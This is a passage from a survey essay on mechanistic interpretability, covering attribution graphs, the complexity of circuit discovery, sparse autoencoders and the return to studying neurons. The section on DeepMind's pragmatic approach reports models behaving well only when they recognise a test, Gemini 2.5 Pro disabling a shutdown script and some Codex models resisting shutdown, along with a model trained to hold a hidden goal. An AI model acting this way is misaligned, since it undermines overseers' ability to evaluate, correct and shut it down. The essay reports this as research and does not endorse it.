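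Anthropic automated much of this work with attribution graphs, which it introduced in March 2025 in *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Its researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute for the model's neurons. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to reproduce the neurons' output, and each of its features can contribute to all later layers.

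The researchers then choose one prompt. They hold the attention fixed at its values in the original model and add correction terms for the substitute's errors, so that the final output exactly matches the original's. With the attention fixed, they can calculate how strongly each active feature affects each later one. These effects form a graph that links the words of the prompt to the answer. The researchers drop the weakest connections, group similar features by hand, and test the resulting explanation by changing those features in the original model.

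In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", as the explanation predicted. The model had identified the state as an intermediate step.

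Anthropic reported that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method can't show why the model attends to some parts of a prompt more than others, because it holds attention fixed. The graphs also contain correction terms, which stand for computation that no feature accounts for. Each graph describes a single prompt and doesn't show whether the model uses the same mechanism on others.

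The figure of a quarter is informal, because Anthropic's researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves whether an explanation was satisfying. It also comes from one method applied to models that have since been replaced, so it is weak evidence of what will eventually be possible. But models have advanced too, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warns that it may widen as models grow.

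### Skill that people cannot put into words

Another argument is that people can't spell out even their own judgements. Hendrycks and Hiscott observe that drivers often struggle to say why they chose one parking space over the next. Many small influences went into the choice, most of them unconscious. This is an example of Polanyi's paradox, which they quote as "we know more than we can tell". Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore think it ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of a model of similar complexity. They add that nobody has shown that a model's reasoning consists of steps a person could grasp.

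The paradox shows that people who have a skill may be a poor source of information about how it works, but not that nobody else can find out. English speakers say "a big red house" and feel that "a red big house" is wrong, though most of them couldn't state the rule. Linguists can describe it because they study many sentences from outside. Researchers who study a network are in an even better position because they have complete access to its workings.

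Sarkar doubts that access to a model's weights and activations is much of an advantage. They may be at the wrong level of detail, and knowing how every part works doesn't guarantee that anyone can predict the whole. This fairly describes the current state of the field, but it is an argument about finding the right level of description and doesn't depend on the limits of introspection.

Hinton's remark about pedestrians also needs qualifying. Programmers failed to write rules for recognising pedestrians before any machine could recognise them. Extracting rules from a network that already recognises pedestrians is a different task, and may be easier. For example, few programmers would have thought of making a computer add by rotating points around a circle, but researchers recognised this method in a network that used it.

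The parking example may still point to a real difficulty, because the driver's choice may have no explanation beyond the sum of several hundred slight preferences. If a model's judgements are like that, a complete account of them would be a list too long to be of much use to anyone, even if every item made sense. The argument from tacit skill would then become the argument from size.

### Computations without a shortcut

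The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its outcome with much less work than the process itself takes. A stone's fall is reducible, because a formula gives the stone's position after three seconds without anyone having to calculate its earlier positions. Wolfram's best-known examples of irreducible processes are simple programs that fill a grid with black and white cells, working out each row from the one above by a fixed rule. For some rules, nobody has found a way to get the millionth row without computing all the rows before it.

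*On AI "Black Boxes"*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, quotes Wolfram applying this idea to machine learning. Training keeps whatever works, whether or not anyone could understand it. Wolfram thinks that requiring the results to be understandable would exclude irreducible processes, and would probably prevent machine learning's successes too. He thinks people can trace every step of a trained network but shouldn't expect a "global human-level explanation". The essay concludes that, if he is right, more powerful networks will be less interpretable.

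The mathematics of neural networks gives a reason to take this view seriously. Yip and colleagues point out that if a network's layers only multiplied and added, any number of them would collapse into one, because the product of several matrices is a single matrix. A ReLU between the layers prevents this, so a description of the network generally has to keep track of every layer separately.

But irreducibility only rules out shortcuts to the details, and explanations often don't need the details. Nobody can predict every move of a strong chess program without running it or doing equivalent work, but someone who knows roughly how it searches and evaluates positions can predict that it will beat an amateur, and explain why. Sarkar gives the example of three bodies that attract one another by gravity. No general formula gives their paths, so astronomers have to calculate them step by step. Sarkar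 argues that results obtained this way need explaining in their own terms, but few astronomers would say that gravity leaves the paths unexplained.

It is also unproven that trained networks are irreducible to any great extent. Compact proofs are shortcuts, since they establish facts about a network's behaviour on all inputs with far less computation than trying every input. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a shortcut even for untrained networks, whose weights are random. The usual way to estimate such a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. The paper's method doesn't run the network at all, and the paper shows in theory and in experiments that this is substantially more efficient when the layers are wide.

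This result is about averages over many inputs, so it offers no shortcut for predicting a chatbot's answer to a particular question. But it shows that a computation can look disordered in detail and still have properties that people can work out by analysis, so whether a network is reducible depends on what somebody wants to know about it.

### The cost of searching for an explanation

Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. The hardest problems in the class are "NP-complete", and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for them all. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, an assumption they write as P ≠ NP.

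Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, apply this theory to the search for circuits. They study multilayer perceptrons, networks made of plain layers of neurons, which are also a component of transformers. One of their problems is this:

- **Given:** a network *M*, an input *x* and a whole number *u*.
- **Find:** a circuit *C* of at most *u* neurons from *M* such that *C*(*x*) = *M*(*x*) with all other neurons deleted, or report that there is none.

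Deciding whether a network contains a circuit of a given size or smaller that matches its output on one input is NP-complete. Checking a candidate takes only one run of the circuit, but a network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ possible subsets, and every known method needs a huge search in some cases. If the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, the problem is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe to be harder still. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and even when a circuit close to the smallest size would be acceptable.

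Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, had already proved similar results for explanations in terms of the input. They call a set of input properties a sufficient reason if those properties fix the model's answer, whatever the rest of the input is. In their example, a journal's software rejects a paper because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of its content. They compared three types of model that answer yes or no, where a perceptron is a network with no hidden layers:

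| Question | Decision tree | Perceptron | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most *k* properties flip the answer? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most *k* properties? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some properties are fixed, how many inputs get a "yes"? | Fast | Hard | Hard |

Multilayer perceptrons are never easier than the other two, which fits the common belief that neural networks are harder to interpret. But the table shows why hardness is a poor measure of what people can understand. Decision trees are a standard example of a readable model, yet finding their shortest sufficient reasons is NP-complete. Whether a tree is harder to explain than a perceptron depends on the question. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and they list their focus on the worst case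 as a limitation.

If P ≠ NP, these theorems imply that no program can quickly find the smallest circuit in every network. This limit applies to AI agents as well as people. The theorems don't imply that trained networks are among the difficult ones. Theorists prove hardness by constructing networks that encode puzzles already known to be hard, and real networks may look nothing like these. Programs often solve large NP-complete problems that arise in practice. Adolfi and colleagues note that such programs can be used for the single-input version of their problem, but not in the same way for the version covering all inputs.

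However, they are not very hopeful that trained networks have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, and they judge that the evidence so far is against it. They also use their results to explain why a circuit often matches the model on the inputs that researchers tested but fails on others. A popular search method deletes one component at a time and keeps the deletion if the output hardly changes. This method runs quickly, so it is unlikely to be solving the hard problem.

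Such methods are better suited to the easier problem of finding a circuit that gives the right answer and contains at least one neuron whose removal would change that answer. One way is to delete neurons until the answer changes, then put the last one back. The resulting circuit gives the right answer on that input, but it may contain many neurons that contribute nothing, and it may fail on the next input. Some researchers are now trying to combine practical methods with provable guarantees, as in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which is about automated circuit discovery.

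An explanation can also be hard to find but easy to understand. A mathematical proof can take centuries to find but only an afternoon to follow. Similarly, the smallest circuit in a network might be very hard to locate but simple to read, and researchers don't need the smallest one, only one small enough to understand.

### "No human has" and "no human could"

So far, no one has fully explained a large language model. To show that no one could, critics would need to identify an obstacle that no amount of time, teamwork, teaching or improvement in tools could overcome.

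The size argument comes closest to supporting this view for individuals, since no single person could keep in mind an accurate account of everything a large model does. But people collectively understand airliners well enough to build and repair them, even though no single person understands every part. The size argument would apply to whole communities only if most of a model's behaviour turned out to be edge cases and behaviour with no pattern, which is possible but nobody has shown. The argument from tacit skill supports only the claim that no human has given a full explanation, because it concerns what people can report about themselves and not what others can discover.

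If a computation is irreducible, nothing shorter can predict its result, and this holds for every possible mind. Irreducibility would therefore not support the critics' claim that the limit is a human one, because there would be no better explanation that a more intelligent being could grasp and humans could not. The hardness theorems also apply to every kind of investigator, and they limit the search for the best explanation without making any particular explanation harder to follow.

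All four arguments are about length, access or effort. Alien concepts would be a more specific obstacle, because people could not understand them even with a short description and a patient teacher. To show that models have such concepts, critics would need evidence about both what the models represent and what people can perceive and learn.

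## The view that explanations should be partial and fit a purpose

Some researchers and philosophers judge an explanation by what it lets people do, and expect every explanation to leave something out. A hospital that wants to know why its software flags some patients needs different facts from a developer who wants to stop a chatbot deceiving its users, and neither has to map every circuit in the model. Optimists and critics, by contrast, both judge interpretability by how close it comes to a full explanation.

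### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

Neel Nanda, who led the analysis of the network that learned to add, went on to run the interpretability team at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. In December 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had dropped the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It would instead work on whatever seemed most likely to help make very capable AI safe and measure its progress on practical tasks.

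One reason was the team's disappointment with sparse autoencoders, on which it had spent much of 2024. It had judged them by how closely the rebuilt activations matched the originals. A perfect match would have been a clear success, but nobody could say how much a somewhat smaller error mattered. The team learned more from practical tests. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false. Autoencoders were good, however, at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that track whether a model has any information about the person or place in a question.

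By 2025 some models had begun to cheat on tasks or behave differently when they recognised a test, which gave researchers more important behaviour to explain. Most existing techniques worked poorly on this behaviour because it involved large models that reason at length and use other software.

The team now relies on what it calls proxy tasks. A proxy task has a measurable result, and success on it should be evidence of progress towards a larger goal that nobody can test directly yet. One example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. The rate of bad behaviour in these tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero, because the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a direction in the model's activations that represented "this is a test".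 When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The proxy task here is to suppress test recognition in an existing model, and the larger goal is to evaluate future models that may behave well only when observed.

The researchers managed this with a very incomplete understanding of the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple subtraction. However, the 8 per cent is ambiguous, because the direction might also have represented some concept related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but lists it as something to check. A fuller account of what the direction represents would help settle this.

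Sometimes the team explains a model's behaviour without looking inside the model. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through a series of maths problems and learned that it would be shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt explicitly asked it not to resist. From its written reasoning, the researchers guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, it always complied. The explanation took little effort to find and led to a correct prediction, but it may not apply to other models. Another research group, Palisade, later found that some Codex models, which specialise in programming, still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.

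The team still hopes that interpretability can provide inexpensive monitors for misuse, show whether alarming behaviour has a harmless cause, and suggest hypotheses that nobody would otherwise consider. It answers "Maybe?" to the question of whether it is just giving up, and admits that it is giving up on complete reverse-engineering. It regards that ambitious work as one reasonable bet among several.

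Critics worry about what this approach will miss. One commenter on the announcement argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for, let alone promised results within ten years. The team agrees this may be right, and its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that raising a score is different from understanding a model, and that researchers should commit to one or the other.

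A proxy task can test understanding, though. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. Success depends on learning something true about the model. But the colleagues also had data that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so they could succeed by searching the text well instead of examining the model. The DeepMind team doubts that the winning methods would all work on a model that had acquired a hidden goal by itself.

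### Understanding the world through a model

Scientists often use a model to learn about something else, such as a disease. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Sullivan (2022) argues that the main obstacle to this is weak evidence that the model's patterns match real-world causes. She calls this "link uncertainty" and thinks it matters more than the model's opacity.

She begins with a model that anyone can follow. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin that had fewer than 30 per cent of its own kind among its neighbours. After enough moves the board separated into blocks. This shows how mild preferences could segregate a city, but knowing every move of every coin would not tell us whether they do segregate real cities. To find that out, social scientists had to study where people choose to live, and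 about twenty years later they found limited evidence that preferences play a part.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

| Network | Evidence linking it to the world | What people can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Detects skin cancer from photographs | Strong: doctors already know that a mole's appearance is a sign of cancer | Why a particular mole deserves a biopsy |
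| Predicts 78 medical problems from patients' records | Mixed: some of its cues may reflect doctors' decisions to order tests | That such prediction is possible, and which patterns to investigate |
| Guesses from dating-site photographs whether people are gay or straight | Weak: it also picks up grooming and photographic conventions | Almost nothing about the origins of sexual orientation |

The network that judged faces was right 91 per cent of the time for men when it chose between two people and had five photographs of each. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. Sullivan objects that grooming has nothing to do with such hormones, and that other evidence counts against the theory. Examining how the network works inside would not provide the missing biological evidence.

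Her argument shows that people can learn from a network they don't fully understand, but not that they can understand the network itself, which she says opacity can prevent. The argument also doesn't help much when the model is what needs explaining. If a chatbot lies to a user, the question is about the chatbot's own computation, and there may be no outside subject, such as a disease or a city, for scientists to study.

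The two kinds of understanding also depend on each other. To judge whether a network has found a real cause or a convenient substitute, scientists need at least a rough idea of which cues it uses. Sullivan allows for this. She requires some high-level knowledge of how a network works, and one way she suggests to get it is from maps showing which parts of an image matter to the network.

### Explanations as idealisations

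A popular tool called LIME explains one decision of an opaque model by building a simpler model that imitates it. To explain why a network labelled a photograph "wolf", LIME makes many copies with different patches greyed out and runs the network on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, in which each patch's weight reflects how much that patch pushed the answer towards "wolf". Copies closer to the original count more in the fit. In a well-known test, LIME showed that a network for telling wolves from huskies was relying on the snow in the background.

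A weighted sum used to explain a network is not what the network computes, and the two sometimes give different results. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) starts from this problem. The computer scientist Rudin had concluded that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong" and that people should stop using such models for high-stakes decisions. Sullivan replies that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth. Scientists routinely use idealisations, which are deliberate distortions that make a theory or model easier to work with. Newton's mechanics is, strictly speaking, false, but students who learn it still come to understand why things fall.

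On this view, LIME's weighted sum is an idealised model of the network. It misdescribes the calculation but correctly identifies the snow as the cue that mattered. Philosophers disagree about how idealisations help. Some think the false parts only make a model convenient, and all the understanding comes from the true parts. Whether or not they are right, the explanation has to be correct about what made the difference, so calling it an idealisation doesn't excuse an error about that.

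One weakness of the comparison with physics is that someone who replaces a network with a weighted sum usually doesn't know what they have left out. A physicist who ignores air resistance does know, and can estimate how much it would slow a cannonball. The person using the weighted sum can measure how often it disagrees with the network on the inputs they tried, but they can't learn from this what the network is doing when the two disagree.

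### Choosing a precision

In *Dmitry's Koan*, the interpretability researcher Dmitry Vaintrob goes beyond the claim that explanations are incomplete: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." Vaintrob illustrates this with two absurd extremes.

A very coarse explanation can account for nearly all of the fall in a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, during training and still predict text poorly. For a Llama model with 80 billion weights, such an explanation could be a count of which words tend to follow which in runs of three or four. Vaintrob notes that these counts predict text less well than GPT-1, OpenAI's primitive language model of 2018. The share of the fall they account for is misleading because loss is logarithmic. Suppose the loss is 11 for the untrained network, 3 for the word counts and 2 for the trained model. The counts then account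 for eight-ninths of the improvement, but a loss of 3 means being as unsure of the next token as if choosing among 20 equally likely ones, while a loss of 2 means choosing among about 7.

An explanation at the finest level of detail would have to cover every accident that affected the weights, including errors in the data, the chance selection of documents, and the random choices in training. It would also have to cover the small errors that arise because networks approximate smooth curves with whatever simple functions their neurons compute, though these errors have no deeper meaning.

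Vaintrob thinks that even explaining only what improves the model's predictions is too much. Networks seem to have spare capacity to memorise individual training examples, and each memorised example improves performance slightly. Counting only what helps on new text doesn't solve the problem. If fans have posted the same quotation from an obscure story a few dozen times, it will probably appear in both the training data and the test data, so a circuit that stores it will count as useful on new text. An explanation at a reasonable level of precision would include the fact that the model stores many such quotations, but not the circuit for each.

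Vaintrob suggests a way to make the chosen precision explicit. Researchers could take weaker versions of a model, such as copies saved earlier in training, and repeat their experiment on the one whose loss matches the precision they want. Circuits that appear later in training belong to finer explanations of the model.

Measuring an explanation by its effect on a model's average loss turns a vague claim to have "explained" the model into one that others can check. However, average loss is a poor guide to importance. A single memorised passage hardly affects it, but would matter a great deal to an author whose work it copies or a patient whose medical record it contains. The right precision therefore depends on the explanation's purpose, and no single number suits everyone.

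### Explaining models in the aggregate

A physical theory can succeed while ignoring almost all the details. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, for example, relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature to the amount of gas without tracking individual molecules. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that neural networks will have a theory of this kind, which they call "learning mechanics". It would mainly describe how networks change during training, and would predict averages and other summary statistics.

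Some regularities already look like physical laws. For networks of a given design, loss falls as a power of the network's size, and of the amounts of data and computation used in training:

loss ∝ (size)^−α

If α were 0.1, for example, every tenfold increase in size would reduce the loss by about a fifth. Researchers can estimate α from experiments, but so far no theory reliably predicts its value or explains why the law holds.

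Another regularity has a partial explanation. Training works by taking steps downhill on a landscape whose height is the loss. Let η set the size of the steps, and let λ be the curvature in the direction where the landscape bends most sharply. In a simple bowl, where the loss at distance *w* from the bottom is λ*w*²/2, the slope is λ*w* and one step changes the distance to

*w* − ηλ*w* = (1 − ηλ)*w*

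If λ is greater than 2/η, the factor in brackets is below −1, so each step overshoots the bottom and lands further from it than before. Real networks are far more complicated than a bowl, but when training uses all the data at every step, λ typically rises to about 2/η and then stays close to it. Theorists can explain why λ levels off (the overshooting pushes the network towards flatter ground), but their explanation of why it rises is less complete.

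These results count against the idea that a large network must be incomprehensible because nobody can follow its parts, but they do so by changing what people are trying to explain. A scaling law predicts an average over many tokens. It doesn't show why a chatbot refused one user's request, which features led it to refuse, or whether it would refuse again if the user changed a word. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, and expect it to work alongside interpretability, as physics does with biology.

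The comparison with a gas also makes models seem easier to explain than they are. Gas molecules are interchangeable and nobody cares what any one of them does, whereas a model's features differ from one another and a single answer can do serious harm. Simon and colleagues deliberately prefer accurate predictions of the average case to guarantees about the worst case. This is sensible for explaining how training works, but it offers little reassurance about rare failures.

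### What a partial explanation leaves out

A partial explanation may omit the rare feature that matters most, and readers may not be able to tell from the explanation that anything is missing. Suppose a model does something dangerous on one prompt in a million. Researchers who tested a million random prompts would still have a 37 per cent chance of never seeing it, but over a billion prompts the model would do it about a thousand times.

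The worry is more pressing if the DeepMind team is right that neural networks have some clear structure that drives most of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Interpretability researchers have had their successes with the clear structure and have made little progress on the tail. Larger autoencoders find new concepts in what smaller ones left over as error, so the unexplained remainder contains features as well as noise.

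The team replies that no method has to be complete, because researchers can combine evidence from several. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Nanda discussed the modest target of detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time, with other techniques to find what was missed.

The two percentages describe different risks. If a monitor misses a concept one time in ten, and its misses are independent, it will miss the concept three times in a row only one time in a thousand, so repeated checks will almost always catch it. But the monitor never detects the remaining tenth of the concepts, however long it runs, so only a different kind of method could find them.

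Combining methods can also help estimate how many problems have been missed. Suppose one team finds 20 problems in a model and another, using an unrelated method, finds 15, of which 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60 per cent. If it also found 60 per cent of all the problems, there are about 25. The teams have found 23 between them, so they have missed about two. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. The estimate assumes that the two methods miss problems independently. If both tend to find the easy problems, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

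The tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 show how methods can fail together and how a different one can help. Adding more tests of the same kind would have achieved little, because a model that recognises one test may recognise the others. Changing the model's activations gave a different result because this method didn't depend on the model failing to recognise the test. So the reply is strongest when researchers are looking for problems, since one method can point to a possible problem and another can confirm it. It is much weaker when they want to show that no problem exists, because they also have to know that their methods don't all miss the same problem.

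Many current methods may share a blind spot, because they depend on concepts that people already have. A feature that nobody could recognise might therefore go unnoticed in probes, autoencoders and written reasoning. Tests of the model's behaviour could still reveal the feature's effects, but only if someone happened to try an input that activated it.

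## Whether the parts of a network have meanings people can state

A full explanation in terms of features and circuits depends on finding parts of a network that people can describe. Neurons are the obvious candidates. In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic reported that most neurons in modern language models make sense, though for several years most interpretability researchers had considered neurons close to unreadable. Networks, the tools for studying them and the rules for deciding what counts as readable have all changed since the early studies.

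### Why researchers gave up on neurons

A well-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed to be at least as polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

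Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of an older model, GPT-2, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, and a model then tried to predict the neuron's activations from the explanation alone. OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons but acknowledged that people wrote better ones. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata, who started the project, puts the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7 per cent by the project's most generous measure.

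Another group checked GPT-4's explanations more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). If a neuron stands for a concept, it should respond to every text that mentions the concept and to no others, and changing its activation should change what the model does with the concept. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and changing the neurons' activations had little of the predicted effect.

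Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. One of them graded neurons and sparse autoencoder features by hand, without knowing which was which. The grader scored each one out of 14, giving more points when they could explain it confidently and specifically, in a way that fitted both the text that activated it and the words it made more likely. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the grader could not form a hypothesis about it.

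### What sparse autoencoders found and left out

Results like these persuaded many researchers to stop reading neurons directly. Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the 512 neurons' activations. An autoencoder of this kind approximates the activations on each token by a sum:

**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + *f*₃**d**₃ + …

Here **x** is the list of 512 activations and **b** is a constant. Each **d** is a direction in activation space standing for one feature, and the *f* in front of it is the feature's strength. Training penalises large totals of *f*, so most strengths are zero on any given token. The version the researchers studied most closely had 4,096 features, eight for every neuron.

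The grader scored samples from different parts of each feature's range, and the median sample got 12 out of 14. Nobody had thought to look for some of the features. The smallest autoencoder, with 512 features, had one for base64, a code that turns computer data into strings of letters and digits. The larger one had three. One responded mostly to letters in such strings and another to digits, but the third seemed to follow no rule. The researchers eventually noticed that the strings it responded to decoded into ordinary text. This is a small reason for optimism, because a feature that looked meaningless could be explained in one sentence.

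Another feature responded to Hebrew and made Hebrew characters more likely. The researchers searched for a single neuron that had Hebrew among the examples that activated it most strongly, and found none. The model apparently represented Hebrew through a combination of neurons, as the superposition hypothesis predicts.

To measure how much the autoencoder missed, Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. They then compared the damage to the model's predictions with the damage from deleting the layer's output. The reconstruction from 4,096 features did 21 per cent as much damage, so it recovered 79 per cent of what the layer contributes to prediction. The largest autoencoder had 131,072 features, 32 times as many, and still recovered only 94.5 per cent, even though the model had just one layer. The researchers expected each further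 gain to take more and more features.

These percentages measure lost predictive performance, not the share of the activations that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. They also don't show whether people can understand the recovered part. Bricken and colleagues warned that some of their features were probably still polysemantic at low activations.

Enthusiasm for the method grew and then faded. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, techniques that had worked on tiny models were failing on real ones by 2024 and 2025. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring passage, or to text unrelated to religion. Different teams also extracted different features from the same model. By then, Google DeepMind's team had found that autoencoders did poorly in several practical tests, and studying the neurons themselves began to seem worth another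 try.

### The return to neurons

Arora and colleagues, who found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as an autoencoder's, also traced circuits directly through the neurons in January 2026. In October, Cammarata, now at Goodfire, made the much broader claim that neurons are a network's natural parts and that the field, Cammarata included, had misread the evidence that convinced it otherwise.

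Some of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, a network whose last layer had almost no neurons that researchers could interpret. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but added improvements that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. Cammarata judged 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the retrained network's last layer easy to interpret. Retraining the original design still produced messy deep layers, so better tools alone don't explain the difference. The experiment is good evidence that the mess in this famous example came from the network's design.

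Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. Neurons in such models can output large negative numbers as well as large positive ones, and Cammarata judges these two "poles" of each neuron separately. As a rough guide, Cammarata reports that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

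*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with more formal tests. It also comes from Goodfire, and Cammarata co-wrote it. The tests used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model. Each layer of such a model contains many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

The first test was whether the model needs all its activations. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' activations to zero on each pass through the model raised the loss by 2.9 per cent.

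Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier parts of the model drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare second one for tornadoes. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each. Given only the description, a second model distinguished passages that would activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. An imprecise description can pass this test. If a neuron responded to passages about Colorado, the description "places in the American West" would separate them from random text but not from passages about Utah. The second model could also raise many false alarms when a neuron rarely fires. If a neuron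 fires on one passage in a thousand and the model misclassifies 5 per cent of both activating and non-activating passages, it would wrongly flag about 50 passages for each one that activates the neuron.

A harder test replaced neurons with their descriptions. The researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then filled in activations that a model had guessed token by token from the description. Where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. Bricken and colleagues had thought of such a test in 2023, but estimated that running it on 100,000 features would cost at least $12,500 for a single passage of 4,096 tokens. The test comes close to measuring explanatory faithfulness, because the rest of the model has to use the activations guessed from the description. But the repair was incomplete, and small errors in single neurons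 could build up if descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once.

The most independent support comes from Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, who worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Most earlier studies asked what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap looked at what it does next. A neuron with activation *a* adds

*a* × **w**

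to the model's running state, where **w** is a list of numbers that stays fixed after training. However varied the inputs that activate it, the neuron can only push the model along one line, forwards or backwards.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires in two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to write "John". The software is John the Ripper, and tradition names John as the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention the name. In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers.

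They read **w** with the Jacobian lens, which averages over many pieces of text to estimate which words a direction makes the model more likely to produce. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in the text add a lot of noise to this average, and developed a version of the lens that discards most of the noise. The lens also describes directions in terms of words, so it may be less informative about a neuron whose function is hard to put into words.

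### Superposition or growth

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is only one possible explanation for it. Cammarata proposes another, "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first detects one thing and then, during training, comes to detect related things as well. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw the neuron only after training might conclude that it detected two unrelated things.

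Superposition predicts that a smaller network should have more neurons that respond to arbitrary mixtures of features, while recursive generalization predicts that its neurons should respond to broader categories. Cammarata trained the improved InceptionV1 at sizes that differed by a factor of up to 300 and found broader categories in the smaller networks. A small network had one neuron for cars of many kinds, and larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

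Cammarata also retracts the example that introduced superposition to the field. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the feature there, and that later neurons would recover it by recombining the dog neurons' activations. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

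This weakens the case for superposition in large networks but does not refute it, and Elhage and colleagues did observe superposition in tiny ones. Its role in real models is less clear. *Computation in superposition* takes the view that networks store knowledge this way, but acknowledges that there are few concrete examples of a network using superposition to compute.

The Hebrew feature is hard to explain on Cammarata's view. If a network had too little room for a Hebrew neuron, it should have had a broader one, perhaps for unfamiliar alphabets, but the neuron most closely correlated with the feature had a correlation of only 0.1. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports a similar problem in AlexNet, an early image classifier, where certain combinations of neurons gave explanations that were both more complete and easier to understand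 than those from individual neurons. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet and Anthropic's one-layer model are small and old, and that neurons in newer designs are easier to interpret. But then the readability of neurons would depend on how engineers currently build networks, and later designs could make them less readable again.

Bricken and colleagues identified another source of polysemantic neurons. For example, a model might have a single neuron that is either on or off, and face four equally common situations that each call for a different next token (A, B, C or D).

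- If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82.
- If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to choose between two tokens. Its average loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

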